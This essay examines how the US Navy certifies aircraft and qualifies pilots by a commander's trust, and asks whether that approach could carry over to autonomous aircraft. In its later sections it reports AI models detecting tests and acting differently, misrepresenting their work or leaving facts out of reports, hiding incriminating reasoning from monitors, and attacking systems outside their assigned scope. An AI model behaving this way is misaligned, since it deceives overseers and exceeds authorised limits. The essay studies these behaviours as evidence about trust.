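# Certifying autonomous systems for operational use, and the limits of qualification by trust

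## What is being certified when a machine replaces a pilot?

Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that people may use a system within stated limits. For aircraft, it is paired with a finding that the pilot is fit to fly. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to assess, because software makes the decisions and nobody aboard or on the ground directs it. Armed forces want such aircraft for dull, dirty and dangerous missions, and to save money. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a doctoral dissertation written while he was a serving US naval officer, Costello (2020) rates the budgetary gain as the largest advantage and expects savings to begin as soon as the services no longer have to train aircrew.

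In US naval aviation, engineers at Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) judge the aircraft, and a squadron's commanding officer judges the pilot. If the evidence satisfies the engineers, they issue a flight clearance, also called a safety-of-flight certification. Costello describes this as certifying that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission with that aircraft. Pilot candidates must log a minimum of flight time and show that they know the procedures, but the commanding officer withholds full qualification until he or she trusts their decisions in off-nominal conditions (those outside the plan), such as a failure, bad weather or an unexpected obstacle. Costello calls the engineers' work risk mitigation and the commanding officer's a trust process.

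Rules covering the whole US Department of Defense make the same split. The department's airworthiness instruction (DoD, 2024) requires approval of the air system before flight and, in a separate paragraph, requires every operator to hold a rating or qualification. The second requirement also covers unmanned aircraft, so it is still written for aircraft that have an operator, even if that operator is on the ground.

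The engineers' finding is that a flight will be acceptably safe if a qualified pilot flies the aircraft. Without a pilot, the finding may still be true, but it loses most of its use because it gives no assurance that the aircraft is safe. The commanding officer also has no pilot to get to know, and there is no aircraft commander (the pilot with final responsibility for the aircraft and its mission) to answer for what happens. Costello found in 2020 that the Navy had no approved method for filling the gap. He attributed this mainly to a lack of demand, since nobody had yet brought the officials an autonomous system mature enough to need one.

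### Automation and autonomy

Pilots have long handed parts of their job to machines. Costello dates the first autopilot for straight and level flight to 1914. With this kind of automation, a machine carries out predetermined responses to situations its designers foresaw, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions without human direction, including in situations that nobody programmed individually. Real cases are harder to classify than these definitions suggest.

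US aircraft carriers have a system that can land a jet on the deck with no input from the pilot. A Nimitz-class carrier has four arresting wires about 50 feet apart, and the ideal touchdown point for the jet's tail hook is halfway between the second and third. Costello reports that a full certification of the system takes 30 to 40 flight hours, and that its main criterion is 95% confidence that the mean touchdown point lies within 15 feet of the ideal one. The Navy recertifies each carrier's system every 24 months. The deck pitches and the wind shifts in combinations that no designer listed individually, so in a sense the system does meet unforeseen situations. It still counts as automation because the designers fixed the correct result in advance, and a tester can measure in feet how far a landing misses it.

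Even this certificate depends on a pilot. A system that meets a criterion about the mean can still fly a bad approach, and the pilot has to guard the controls and take over if something goes wrong. Except in extreme circumstances, the Navy allows only pilots who have completed at least one six-month deployment to use the mode on its carriers, because a newcomer might not recognise an approach that has become unsafe.

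If an MQ-8 Fire Scout, the Navy's unmanned helicopter, loses its radio link and flies to a point its crew picked before take-off, it is carrying out a stored instruction. Nobody can direct it for a while, but that does not make it autonomous. The Navy relied on this kind of behaviour with the X-47, an experimental jet that in July 2013 made the first carrier landing by a large fixed-wing drone. Most of the technical record is proprietary, so Costello relied on interviews with members of the test team. By their account, the programmers hard-coded every emergency procedure. If the X-47 lost its link, it would either fly a pre-planned approach to one of three airports, through airspace already cleared for it, or ditch in the ocean. A human could override it as long as the link held. On that basis, the Navy and the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil regulator, gave it limited approval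 for its demonstration flights.

A helicopter pilot choosing where to land, whether in an open field beside a highway or a gap between buildings in a city, has to weigh several factors that change during the approach. Nobody can specify the right spot beforehand, and two good pilots may well pick different ones. When software chooses the spot, as on the AACUS helicopter whose test flights Costello analysed, a tester has no fixed touchdown point to measure the error from.

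For certification, the difference between automation and autonomy depends on how much of the system's response the designers settled beforehand, not on how hard the flying is or whether a human is absent. Landing a jet on a moving deck is about as hard as flying gets, but a system that does it is still automation. The difference is also one of degree. A lost-link routine that picks among three airports according to the remaining fuel is automation, because a test team can try every branch. If the routine could pick any field in a county based on what its sensors detect, it would no longer be automation, but there is no obvious point between the two cases where the change happens.

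### Why "non-deterministic" misleads

Costello restates the distinction as one between deterministic and non-deterministic behaviour. He calls behaviour deterministic if a known input produces a known behaviour, as in ordinary "if, then, else" programming, and non-deterministic if nobody can determine the exact behaviour from the input conditions. Computer scientists use the words more narrowly, calling a program deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

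Landing software can be fully deterministic in the narrow sense and still surprise the people who wrote it. Given the same laser scan of the ground, it will pick the same site again. But no two approaches yield the same scan, because dust, sensor noise and the angle of approach all vary, and a difference of a few centimetres in the measured height of a bush can change which clearing the software picks. There are far more possible inputs than any test team can try. Specialists call this state-space explosion, and Costello notes that in 2015 a working group drawn from the US services' research and test organisations listed it among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. A route planner that draws random numbers, by contrast, is non-deterministic in the narrow sense. Its engineers can make it repeatable by fixing the starting value of the random sequence, but this does not help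 them predict what it will do over a valley it has never flown.

One of Costello's stronger claims is that officials must allow non-deterministic behaviour because designers cannot anticipate every situation. He is right if "non-deterministic" loosely means unpredictable, but the conclusion doesn't follow if it means that the same inputs can produce different outputs. The aircraft needs to respond sensibly to situations nobody listed, and a strictly deterministic program may be able to do that. Investigators can also replay such a program's failures exactly. But banning random numbers does little to reduce unpredictability, which is what makes certification difficult.

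### How the Navy clears an aircraft

NAVAIR (2016) set out the clearance process in an airworthiness manual. An instruction of June 2022 cancelled that manual, according to HigherGov (2022), a website that summarises contracting documents. The main sequence still appears in NAVAIR's *Non-POR UAS Brief* (2023), a guide for units that want to fly unmanned aircraft from outside NAVAIR's own programmes.

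The process starts with a description of the aircraft and its intended use. Engineers then decide what evidence they will need, and for a larger programme they record this in an agreement negotiated between the programme team and the reviewers. The reviewers are technical area experts, each with authority over one field. Costello says the evidence may range from as little as an expert's opinion to a large body of performance data. Each reviewer reads the evidence in their field and approves or withholds one portion of the clearance. The airworthiness office combines the portions into a single document.

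Some risk always remains. The experts identify it, and an official at the appropriate level must accept it. Where the risk was rated high or serious, the manual also required the fleet or test unit that would fly the aircraft to concur. The office then releases the clearance. An interim clearance is a seven-paragraph message that names the aircraft and the configuration the experts assessed, sets limits, gives procedures and warnings, and carries an expiry date. For a small unmanned aircraft, the phases in NAVAIR's briefing add up to roughly six to nine weeks.

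Costello asked the airworthiness authorities which experts would have to sign if software chose a helicopter's landing site. The initial list had eight entries. Two covered the aircraft's handling and controls, two covered its electronics, and one each covered software, overall safety and how people work with the system. The eighth was the class desk, the engineer responsible for that type of aircraft.

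None of these fields covers deciding where to land. The commanding officer has made that decision until now, so the gap is hardly an oversight. But it means eight competent people could each approve their own portion without anyone judging the decision itself.

NAVAIR's definition of a clearance is also narrower than Costello's. Its 2016 manual says that a clearance does not authorise aircrews or operators, or guarantee that the system will perform its intended function. The lack of that guarantee rarely matters much on a crewed aircraft. If a new radar works badly, the pilot notices and goes home. But on an autonomous helicopter, finding a safe place to land is an intended function, and its failure can kill people. A clearance that covered the airframe but not that function would leave out much of the danger.

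NAVAIR already has a way to clear aircraft that nobody fully trusts. It sorts unmanned aircraft into three airworthiness categories. Those in Category 1 meet standards similar to those for crewed aircraft, have a target of no more than one loss in 100,000 flight hours, and may fly over populated areas without restriction. Category 2 aircraft are allowed one loss in 10,000 hours and may not fly over densely populated areas. Category 3 is for aircraft with a worse loss rate than that, or an unknown one. NAVAIR assumes that they will crash, requires the owner or sponsor to acknowledge this in a letter, and keeps them away from people. This is a precedent for autonomy, but it only works where a bad decision does little harm beyond losing the machine, and a helicopter bringing supplies to marines has to land near them.

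### Checking the specification and checking the mission

Much of the evidence the experts read comes from verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For example, if a landing program must reject any site that slopes more than seven degrees, engineers can feed it surveyed slopes of six and eight degrees and check its answers. Validation checks that the specification and the system meet the real need. A level site under loose snow passes the slope rule, but the rotor may throw up snow that blinds every sensor on the way down. More verification will not find that fault, because the program is doing what its specification requires.

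Military flight testing is similarly divided into developmental and operational test, and a system can pass the first and fail the second. In developmental test, graduates of a test pilot school fly controlled test points against the written requirements. Costello's example is a pass-or-fail requirement that the aircraft reach Mach 1.4 at 10,000 feet in a level acceleration. In operational test, pilots with fleet experience find out whether typical users can accomplish the mission in realistic conditions. His example is joining a strike by several aircraft against a remote target in contested airspace.

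Removing the pilot affects operational test more. A fleet pilot uses judgement to work around many of the equipment's shortcomings, so a pass is partly the pilot's achievement. Without a pilot, the same trial tests the software's decisions, and only in the conditions that happened to occur during the trial.

### What the certificate would have to cover

One part of the certificate concerns the vehicle, and the existing process carries over fairly well because engineers know how to show that an airframe, an engine and a flight control system are sound. Software is harder because NAVAIR clears a defined configuration. Under the 2016 manual, any change to flight control software, or to a system that supplies data to it, could require a new or revised clearance. Costello asks how officials could go on trusting a system that learns after they have approved it. Under a rule like the manual's, a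 program that rewrites itself in service would repeatedly fall outside its clearance.

The certificate would also have to cover decisions. Today, a commanding officer judges whether a person is fit to make them. A pilot's qualification is broad and allows its holder to decide where to land, when to turn back and whether to attempt the task at all. A certificate for a decision engine, the software that chooses what the vehicle does, would need to list each decision it covers, because evidence that the software picks good landing places does not show that it will abandon a mission when it should.

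Certification also covers the conditions in which the findings about the vehicle and its decisions both hold. Every flight clearance already has an envelope of speeds, heights, loads and winds. For an autonomous system, Costello extends the idea to a clearance envelope, the set of conditions and actions within which the authority allows the system to operate. The software may choose for itself inside the envelope but must revert to predetermined behaviour at the edge, much as the X-47 did on losing its link. A commanding officer sets no such boundary for a pilot, and qualifies the pilot specifically to handle situations the plan does not cover. With a machine, safety depends heavily on what happens at the edge. The aircraft has to detect that it is leaving the envelope, possibly with the same sensors whose failure is pushing it out, and the predetermined response has to be safe from wherever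 the aircraft is, which for a helicopter may be fifty feet above the trees and short of fuel.

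## How is a military pilot judged fit to command an aircraft?

A US Navy helicopter pilot who joins a first fleet squadron can already fly the aircraft. The squadron expects the pilot to qualify as a helicopter aircraft commander during the posting, which lasts about 36 months. According to Costello, the pilot must qualify as second pilot, complete a training syllabus, build up flight hours, pass an oral board and earn the commanding officer's trust.

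The requirements come from CNAF M-3710.7, naval aviation's manual of general flight rules. The Bureau of Naval Personnel still cited the manual in February 2026, in *Administration of Enlisted Flight Orders, Critical Skill Incentive Pay*. Costello took his figures from the edition he had in 2020, and the Navy may have changed them since.

### Hours, flights and examinations

A second pilot must show proficiency in ground handling, normal and emergency flying, navigation, tactics, and flight at night and on instruments. The emergency flying includes autorotation, which means bringing a helicopter down without engine power. The pilot must also hold a current instrument rating, answer oral or written questions on subjects from weight and balance to first aid, and take a standardised check that the Navy calls a NATOPS evaluation.

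An aircraft commander needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, so up to 350 hours of that minimum could come from aeroplanes. The commanding officer also sets a minimum for the particular class and model. The next superior in command may waive a minimum for a candidate who has demonstrated ability if the unit's mission requires it.

The other requirements are not numerical. The candidate must have a second pilot's knowledge and skill "to an advanced degree", show the judgement to accomplish every task in the unit's mission, and be able to command and train a crew. If the unit works in detachments, the candidate must also show the leadership to run one.

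To qualify, candidates must pass 17 syllabus events, totalling 36 flight hours, in which they learn to land at unprepared sites. They learn a checklist called SWEEP, which covers the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, an escape route and the engine power available. For some items, the pilot compares a reading with a limit, such as a crosswind limit of 5 to 10 knots. Other items take experience to judge. For example, the rotor wash will blow a tumbleweed out of the way, but a tall bush underneath can tip the aircraft over, and the pilot has to tell from about 200 feet up which objects are a threat.

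### The oral board

Costello observed three boards for candidates from two squadrons, HSC-14 and HSM-73. The senior member was typically the squadron's second-in-command. The other members were one junior officer and four or five department heads from areas such as safety, maintenance and tactics. The candidate was usually two ranks below the department heads, a gap meant to add stress. A board typically lasted two hours.

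The junior officer asked questions that tested only memory, such as the oil pressure limit at a given engine setting or the number of rescue swimmers required for a search over water. The department heads then described situations the candidate might face as an aircraft commander and asked what he or she would do. They drew on their own experience and the squadron's work, so HSC-14's boards asked more about logistics and rescue, and HSM-73's more about mission-critical decisions. The senior member recommended candidates who convinced him or her that they understood the situation, knew what the aircraft could do and could think beyond the standard answer. The commanding officer made the final decision.

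The commanding officer of a third squadron, HSM-71, told Costello that he asks his candidates how they would respond to a request to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery. The question has no right answer. Presumably he listens for how the candidate weighs who needs the flight, what else could be tried, and when to refuse.

Costello notes that boards vary drastically between squadrons, partly because their missions differ and partly because squadron leadership changes every 15 months. A candidate who comes up for qualification a year later could face quite different questions, and perhaps a different standard. Because of this turnover, the officer who signs may have been in command for only a few months, and may therefore rely heavily on what the department heads have seen.

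### What the Navy measures and what it judges

The Department of Defense's *Inspectors General Checklist* shows roughly how much of this an outsider can verify. Inspectors ask whether aircrew passed their written examinations before their evaluation flights, whether the squadron audits each person's qualification file on arrival and once a year, and whether both the evaluator and the commanding officer signed the evaluation report. These are yes-or-no questions. An inspector can establish that the commanding officer signed the report, but not that signing it was the right decision.

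A pilot's hours, examination results and knowledge of limits and procedures can be measured, but the commanding officer's trust depends on the pilot's decisions in off-nominal conditions, which cannot be measured in the same way. The officer learns about those decisions from flights on which something happened to go wrong, from emergencies that instructors staged, and from what the candidate told the board. The board can cover far more situations than the flights, but a pilot sitting in a room can only say what he or she would do.

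The result is a trust-based qualification. The measured requirements keep out people who are clearly not ready, but the commander's confidence settles who is.

### Civil tests and medical supervision

Civil licensing relies more on written standards. In the United States, an applicant for a pilot's licence takes a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions and then flies with the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the standards, so the examiner and applicant both know beforehand what counts as a pass. Some standards are numerical, such as the requirement that a private pilot in an aeroplane stay within 100 feet of the chosen altitude during a steep turn. The examiner still has to judge how well the applicant recognises and manages risk.

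*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) reports that licensing bodies across professions typically require education, experience and an examination, to ensure at least a minimum level of competence and so protect the public. The Navy also requires all three. But while a civil examiner judges whether a stranger meets the published minimum, a commanding officer decides whether to send a particular pilot out with a crew, and is accountable for the result.

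Medicine has a decision closer to the commander's, called "entrustment", in which supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular activity. On the scale that surgeons used in *Doing well*, a study of trainees in 107 specialist programmes, trainees at the lowest level may only observe, and those at the next may work under direct supervision. Those two levels accounted for 0.3% and 8.5% of the 3,302 assessments, so over 90% were higher. That may reflect how advanced these trainees were, and over a third of the assessments were self-ratings. The main difference from the Navy is that a surgeon can trust a trainee with one operation and not another, whereas an aircraft commander's qualification covers the whole mission.

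Supervisors can only rate what they see. In *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, 825 assessors made 10,034 assessments of 398 medical students. Of these, 1,866 concerned presenting a case aloud and only 109 concerned safety and improvement, about one for every four students. In *Implementing Core Entrustable Professional Activities in Emergency Medicine Clerkships*, by contrast, assessors most often rated recognising a patient who needs urgent care, in 2,346 of 7,707 assessments. A squadron is more like the internal medicine clerkship because real emergencies in flight are rare, which is probably why its boards have to invent them.

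### Whether examiners agree

If expert judgement is a good measure of a pilot, two experts who watch the same pilot should reach similar conclusions. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, tested this with 18 pilots from one airline: six flight examiners, six captains and six first officers. They worked in nine pairs, each made up of two pilots of the same rank. Each pair watched a film of the same simulator flight and agreed on marks from 1 to 5 for the captain in the film in six areas, including knowledge, communication and decision-making. The pairs could replay the film and had the airline's written description of each mark, and everyone had used the marking form before.

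In the film, the crew cannot see the runway at the decision point and break off the approach with fuel running low. The captain suggests a second attempt before diverting. The first officer, worried about the headwind and the weather, wants to go straight to the alternate airport, and they do. A department head might put a similar problem to a Navy candidate.

Nine pairs of assessors gave the captain marks from 2 to 4 for decision-making, with four pairs giving him a 2. Marks for knowledge, which should be easier to assess, ranged from 1 to 5. One pair thought the crew had discussed their options too early, four thought too late, and two thought both. At this airline, a pilot who receives one 1 or three 2s has to repeat the assessment. Two of the three pairs made up of captains would have failed him, and the other seven pairs would have passed him.

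The pairs had noticed different things. Only one, for example, spotted that the captain had asked the control tower for a different altitude from the one the first officer wanted. Roth and colleagues argue that the pairs had good reasons for their marks, so the variation is not random error, and that airlines might use it to provoke discussion in training. That seems right, but a pilot's job can depend on these marks, and the pairs' good reasons don't help a pilot who failed with one pair and would have passed with another.

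The study was small, with nine pairs and one film, but it reproduced an earlier result from a larger group. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots of different ranks used a standard form with six criteria, and their ratings varied considerably. The second part of that work matches the nine-pair study in design and numbers, so it is probably the same experiment and not further confirmation. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, three pairs of airline captains assessed the same two filmed scenarios, and some gave different assessments for the same or similar reasons.

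Training might help, though the evidence is mixed. Roth and colleagues cite earlier research in which three years of training did little to improve agreement among airline instructors. The FAA's *Reliability of CRM Evaluations* is more encouraging. During rater training, instructors at a regional airline scored 0.85 on an index where 1 is full agreement, but they were rating technical performance, not crew resource management (CRM), the part of flying that concerns teamwork and decisions. Most of the other figures, from 0.66 to 0.88, measure internal consistency, or whether the marks in a set rise and fall together. An instructor who lets one overall impression influence every mark will do well on that measure, even if no one else shares the impression.

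In medicine, *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment* estimates that a dependable rating of a trainee anaesthetist requires at least 12 assessments, covering three activities and made by four supervisors. The ratings had no practical consequences for the trainees, and people may rate differently when there are consequences. Supervisors and trainees disagreed about the right level of supervision in 33% of cases, and trainees tended to rate themselves as slightly less independent than their supervisors rated them.

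A Navy board has more than four members, but they all hear the same answers and each other's questions at one sitting. Twelve separate assessments would contain more information. The squadron may well have that many from the candidate's flights, but they help only if someone recorded them and the commanding officer considers them.

Narrower questions also seem to help. *Development of an Assessment for Entrustable Professional Activity (EPA) 10* describes a test of emergency care for medical students that combined a checklist of critical actions with an overall rating of trust. It reports adequate agreement between raters for three of four simulated cases. Such a checklist works when doctors know in advance what the patient needs, such as a blood transfusion for internal bleeding, but nobody could write one for HSM-71's one-way mission.

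### Whether the judgements predict anything

Examiners could agree perfectly and still be wrong about how someone will perform later. The largest test of this comes from medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. The data include each doctor's written examination score and the ratings given at the end of residency, the supervised training after medical school.

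Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). The average rate was 3.5%, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand stays. Patients of the top-scoring doctors also had 9.3% fewer readmissions within a week. Overall ratings did not predict deaths. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 7-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, which is consistent with no difference or a modest one in either direction.

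This finding is evidence against the assumption that people who have watched a trainee at work must know more than a written test can show. It says less about expert judgement in general, because the study was observational and death within a week is only one measure of a doctor. ACGME-I (2025), the international arm of the body that accredits US residency programmes, reports a study of doctors in adult primary care in which those rated higher for professionalism and communication had patients who reported better experiences during the doctor's first year of independent practice. Supervisors may be better at judging how a trainee treats people than whether the trainee's patients will survive. An aircraft commander needs both kinds of ability, because the job involves leading a crew as well as making decisions about the aircraft.

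All such studies can compare only people who qualified. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* explains that doctors who fail the US medical licensing examinations never practise, and that their absence from the data probably makes the examinations look less predictive than they are. The same would apply to pilots. If a commanding officer correctly refuses a dangerous candidate, that candidate never commands an aircraft, so no accident record will show that the refusal was right.

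None of this research covers commanding officers' decisions. Costello watched boards and interviewed commanders, but he did not have two boards assess the same candidate or compare their conclusions with how the pilots later performed. He mentions several fatal accidents over about 15 years in which naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings, so qualified pilots evidently do sometimes choose badly. But the accidents alone don't show how good the commanders' judgement was, because that would also require knowing how many landings went well and what the commanders had thought of the pilots involved.

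The Navy could in principle study how accurate commanders' judgments are. It could have two boards question the same candidates separately, record each commander's confidence before the decision, and compare it with the pilots' later flying. Without such a study, commanders are unlikely to learn much about their own accuracy. Halldale's *EATS Data*, a trade-press report on airline instructors, quotes a speaker who calls them "lonely riders" because the only feedback they get may come from their students. Commanding officers have a similar problem. Squadron leadership changes every 15 months, so they will often have left before the pilots they judged face a serious emergency while commanding an aircraft.

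## Why does a commander's trust work for people, and does it carry over to machines?

A commanding officer qualifies a pilot for situations that neither of them has met. The flights and the oral board cover very little of what could go wrong on a mission. If that is enough for a reasonable decision, it is because the officer already knows a great deal about people in general. The reasoning seems to depend on four premises:

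1. People perceive the world in much the same way and share common sense, so passing one scenario is evidence about others.
2. A pilot can explain a decision and admit to doubts about it.
3. A pilot has a stake in the outcome, and the Navy can hold him or her to account for it.
4. Each pilot is one individual, so a fault that the officer misses does not turn up in every other cockpit.

If all four hold, a commander who has known a pilot only a short time can be justified in trusting that pilot in situations the plan doesn't cover. Costello observed the boards of two squadrons, whose commanders and seconds-in-command thought engineers could program a helicopter to do simple tasks but doubted that it could match a qualified aircraft commander when something unplanned happened. They were glad not to have the job of certifying such a helicopter.

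### Shared common sense

Suppose a board asks a candidate about a landing site with goats on it, and she says she would make a low pass in the helicopter to scare them off and go elsewhere if they came back. The board can infer, without asking, that she would also keep clear of children and wouldn't try to scare them off with a low pass, because anyone who understands why goats are a problem would know this. But a landing program that rejects sites with goats may only have learned to reject brown shapes on green grass.

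In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Greg Search (2026) describes the first live flight of the autonomy software in a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an unmanned jet designed to fly with crewed fighters. Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate one. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed, and choose its own turns to stay within an area marked on a map. By his account, a human or an ordinary autopilot could have done this easily. The jet made an inappropriate turn, and he sent it onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

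One turn on one flight is weak evidence, but it fits his broader point that a task's difficulty for a human is a poor predictor of its difficulty for software. He suggests that a program trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of another shape, which would not be true of any pilot. A commander who watched the program do well in the rectangle would expect it to handle the other shape and worry about the strike mission, and could be wrong about both.

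Machine vision has a similar weakness. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but not in unusual ones. A child who knows what a bus is can recognise one lying on its side. The example is old for this field, and newer programs may well pass the same test. But developers can fix this failure by adding pictures of overturned buses, which doesn't prepare the program for other cases they didn't anticipate.

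People don't generalise perfectly either. Search thinks a pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 stealth bomber's mission. If people perceive things alike, they also make the same mistakes. In April 1994, US F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings reports that one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident, and argues that people under time pressure are prone to biases that make them overlook relevant information.

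But a commander knows about those biases because he shares them, and instructors can train pilots to guard against them. The useful part of the premise is that other people have a fair idea of where a pilot will go wrong. They don't have this for machines, so testers have to find out where each program fails. Search proposes using simulators to map how reliably the software performs each task, which seems sensible, though the map would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

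A check flight also assumes that the candidate will behave much the same afterwards, but some recent AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently during one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested made the models they studied less likely to misbehave covertly, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites newer work in which models that said they were in a test behaved little differently. This matters for general-purpose language models and any decision engine built on one, but hardly for a program that only picks landing sites from laser scans.

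### Explaining a decision and admitting doubt

When a pilot tells the board that he broke off an approach because he couldn't tell how tall a bush was, the commander learns what the pilot noticed and what he was unsure of. A machine's design determines how much of this it can offer. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the commander of a US Air Force operational test unit, ranks the main approaches. Autopilots that follow written rules are very predictable and easy to explain, but they never do anything new. Programs that learn entirely by trial and error against a score may find new tactics but offer very little explanation. Hybrids fall in between.

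This is awkward because the armed forces want autonomy for situations that the written rules don't cover. In the AlphaDogfight trials of simulated air combat, which Javorsek cites, a program beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. An instructor would ask a human winner why he turned when he did, but a program that learned purely from a score cannot explain its turns.

Language models can explain what they did, but the explanation may not be true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times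 as often. Astra is evidently better, at least on OpenAI's own tests. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a supervisor who relies on reading that reasoning may see less. None of these tests involved aircraft, but they give reason not to assume that a fluent explanation is honest.

People's explanations of their own choices can also be unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who strongly favoured the pair on the far right among four identical pairs of stockings. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. A pilot who explains a choice of landing site may likewise be giving a plausible reason after the fact. A commander can compare the explanation with what other pilots would have noticed, but cannot directly observe how the pilot made the choice.

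Engineers can at least repeat a machine's decision. After a bad landing, they can feed the recorded laser scan back into the program, move the bush by a metre and run it again, thousands of times if necessary, until they know which feature of the scan changed the decision. They can't do this with a pilot, who will remember the first attempt. Replay is probably better than anything a pilot could say for finding the cause of a known failure.

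A machine's record is less useful for failures that have not happened yet. A pilot who lands safely but admits that the dust worried her has given a warning, whereas the record of a machine's safe landing may look like any other. Designers can have the program attach a probability to each answer to indicate its uncertainty. Testers can then check whether about 95% of the sites it rates as 95% safe turn out to be safe. But the results apply only to conditions like those in the test, and the program that failed on the oddly placed vehicles also attached probabilities to its labels. A machine's estimate of its own uncertainty is least dependable in off-nominal conditions, when commanders most need it.

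### Having something to lose

A pilot who chooses a bad landing site may die there, and one who survives will face an investigation and perhaps lose their career. A commander can therefore assume that candidates want to land safely, and concentrate on whether they know how.

Software has no life or career to lose. If it learned by trial and error, it tends to do whatever raised its score in training, which may differ from what its designers wanted. OpenAI tested for this after an incident in which its agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted extra targets, of the kind they were looking for, in the surrounding test equipment, where they weren't supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases. Astra never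 did, though OpenAI warns that this doesn't show it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Anyone testing trained software has to consider whether it has learned to score well without doing the job well, whereas a flight instructor rarely has to worry that a student will alter the marks. For example, a landing program rewarded for quick deliveries might learn to accept marginal sites, and it would look efficient until one of them gave way.

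But having something to lose does not always improve judgement. Cummings lists stress and the fear of physical threat among the things that impair pilots' decisions when they release weapons. Operators of remotely piloted aircraft escape the physical danger but not the time pressure. Software does not continue a bad approach because of fatigue or eagerness to get home. If designers have written down the program's aims, reviewers can also read them, which no commander can do with a pilot. So a machine's lack of fear is a weak objection in itself. But while commanders can normally assume that a pilot wants the right thing, someone has to show that a machine's aims are right.

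### Identical copies

In December 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the taxis' software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Two human drivers might both have made this mistake by coincidence, but the second taxi made it because it was running the same software as the first in nearly the same situation.

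Military aircraft could share faults in the same way. Search writes that all variants of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft have a common autonomy core, which could in theory run on other services' or allies' aircraft. He also points out that even a program with ten thousand years of perfect training data will make an error if its latest update has a bug. Unlike a pilot's good record, which is still relevant next month, a program's record may no longer apply after an update.

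Helicopters that run copies of one program all share any fault in it. Suppose 100 pilots each have an independent 1% chance of a hidden fault that would make them misjudge a landing in blowing snow. On average, one of them has it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. Now suppose 100 helicopters run one program, with a 1% chance that it contains the fault. The average is still one faulty aircraft, but there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. A squadron can absorb the loss of one helicopter but not the loss of all of them, and an enemy who discovered the fault could keep exploiting it.

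In practice, pilots' faults are not fully independent, because pilots share training, and copies of a program do not all encounter blowing snow on the same day. The Navy could also ground the fleet after the first crash. Still, a missed fault in the software matters far more than a missed fault in one pilot, so whoever approves the software needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

Copying also makes software easier to test and correct. Testers who study one copy of a program learn about every copy in the same configuration, whereas a board that spends two hours on one candidate learns almost nothing about the next. Testers can also divide the tests among many machines running at the same time. After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo updated the software across its fleet. A squadron that learns from one pilot's mistake has to teach the lesson to all the others, who may forget it.

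None of the four premises holds for machines as it stands. The lack of shared common sense is the most serious problem, because it prevents a commander from inferring much from a few scenarios. Replay partly compensates when a machine can't explain itself, and much more extensive testing is worthwhile because copies of the machine are identical. A machine might therefore qualify on a large body of evidence, but not on the kind of acquaintance that is enough for a pilot.

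### Trust and trustworthiness

A person can trust something that doesn't deserve it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor them. They distinguished it from trustworthiness, the qualities in the other party that would justify trust: ability, goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, apply the distinction to military machines. They observe that trust means accepting risk, which conventional software testing tries to remove.

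In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't (misuse), and too little leads them to avoid it when they should use it (disuse). If a landing program picks a safe site 99 times in 100 in clear air but only 80 times in 100 in dust, a single level of trust will be wrong for at least one of those conditions. A crew that always uses the program trusts it too much in dust, and a crew that never uses it gives up a good tool in clear air.

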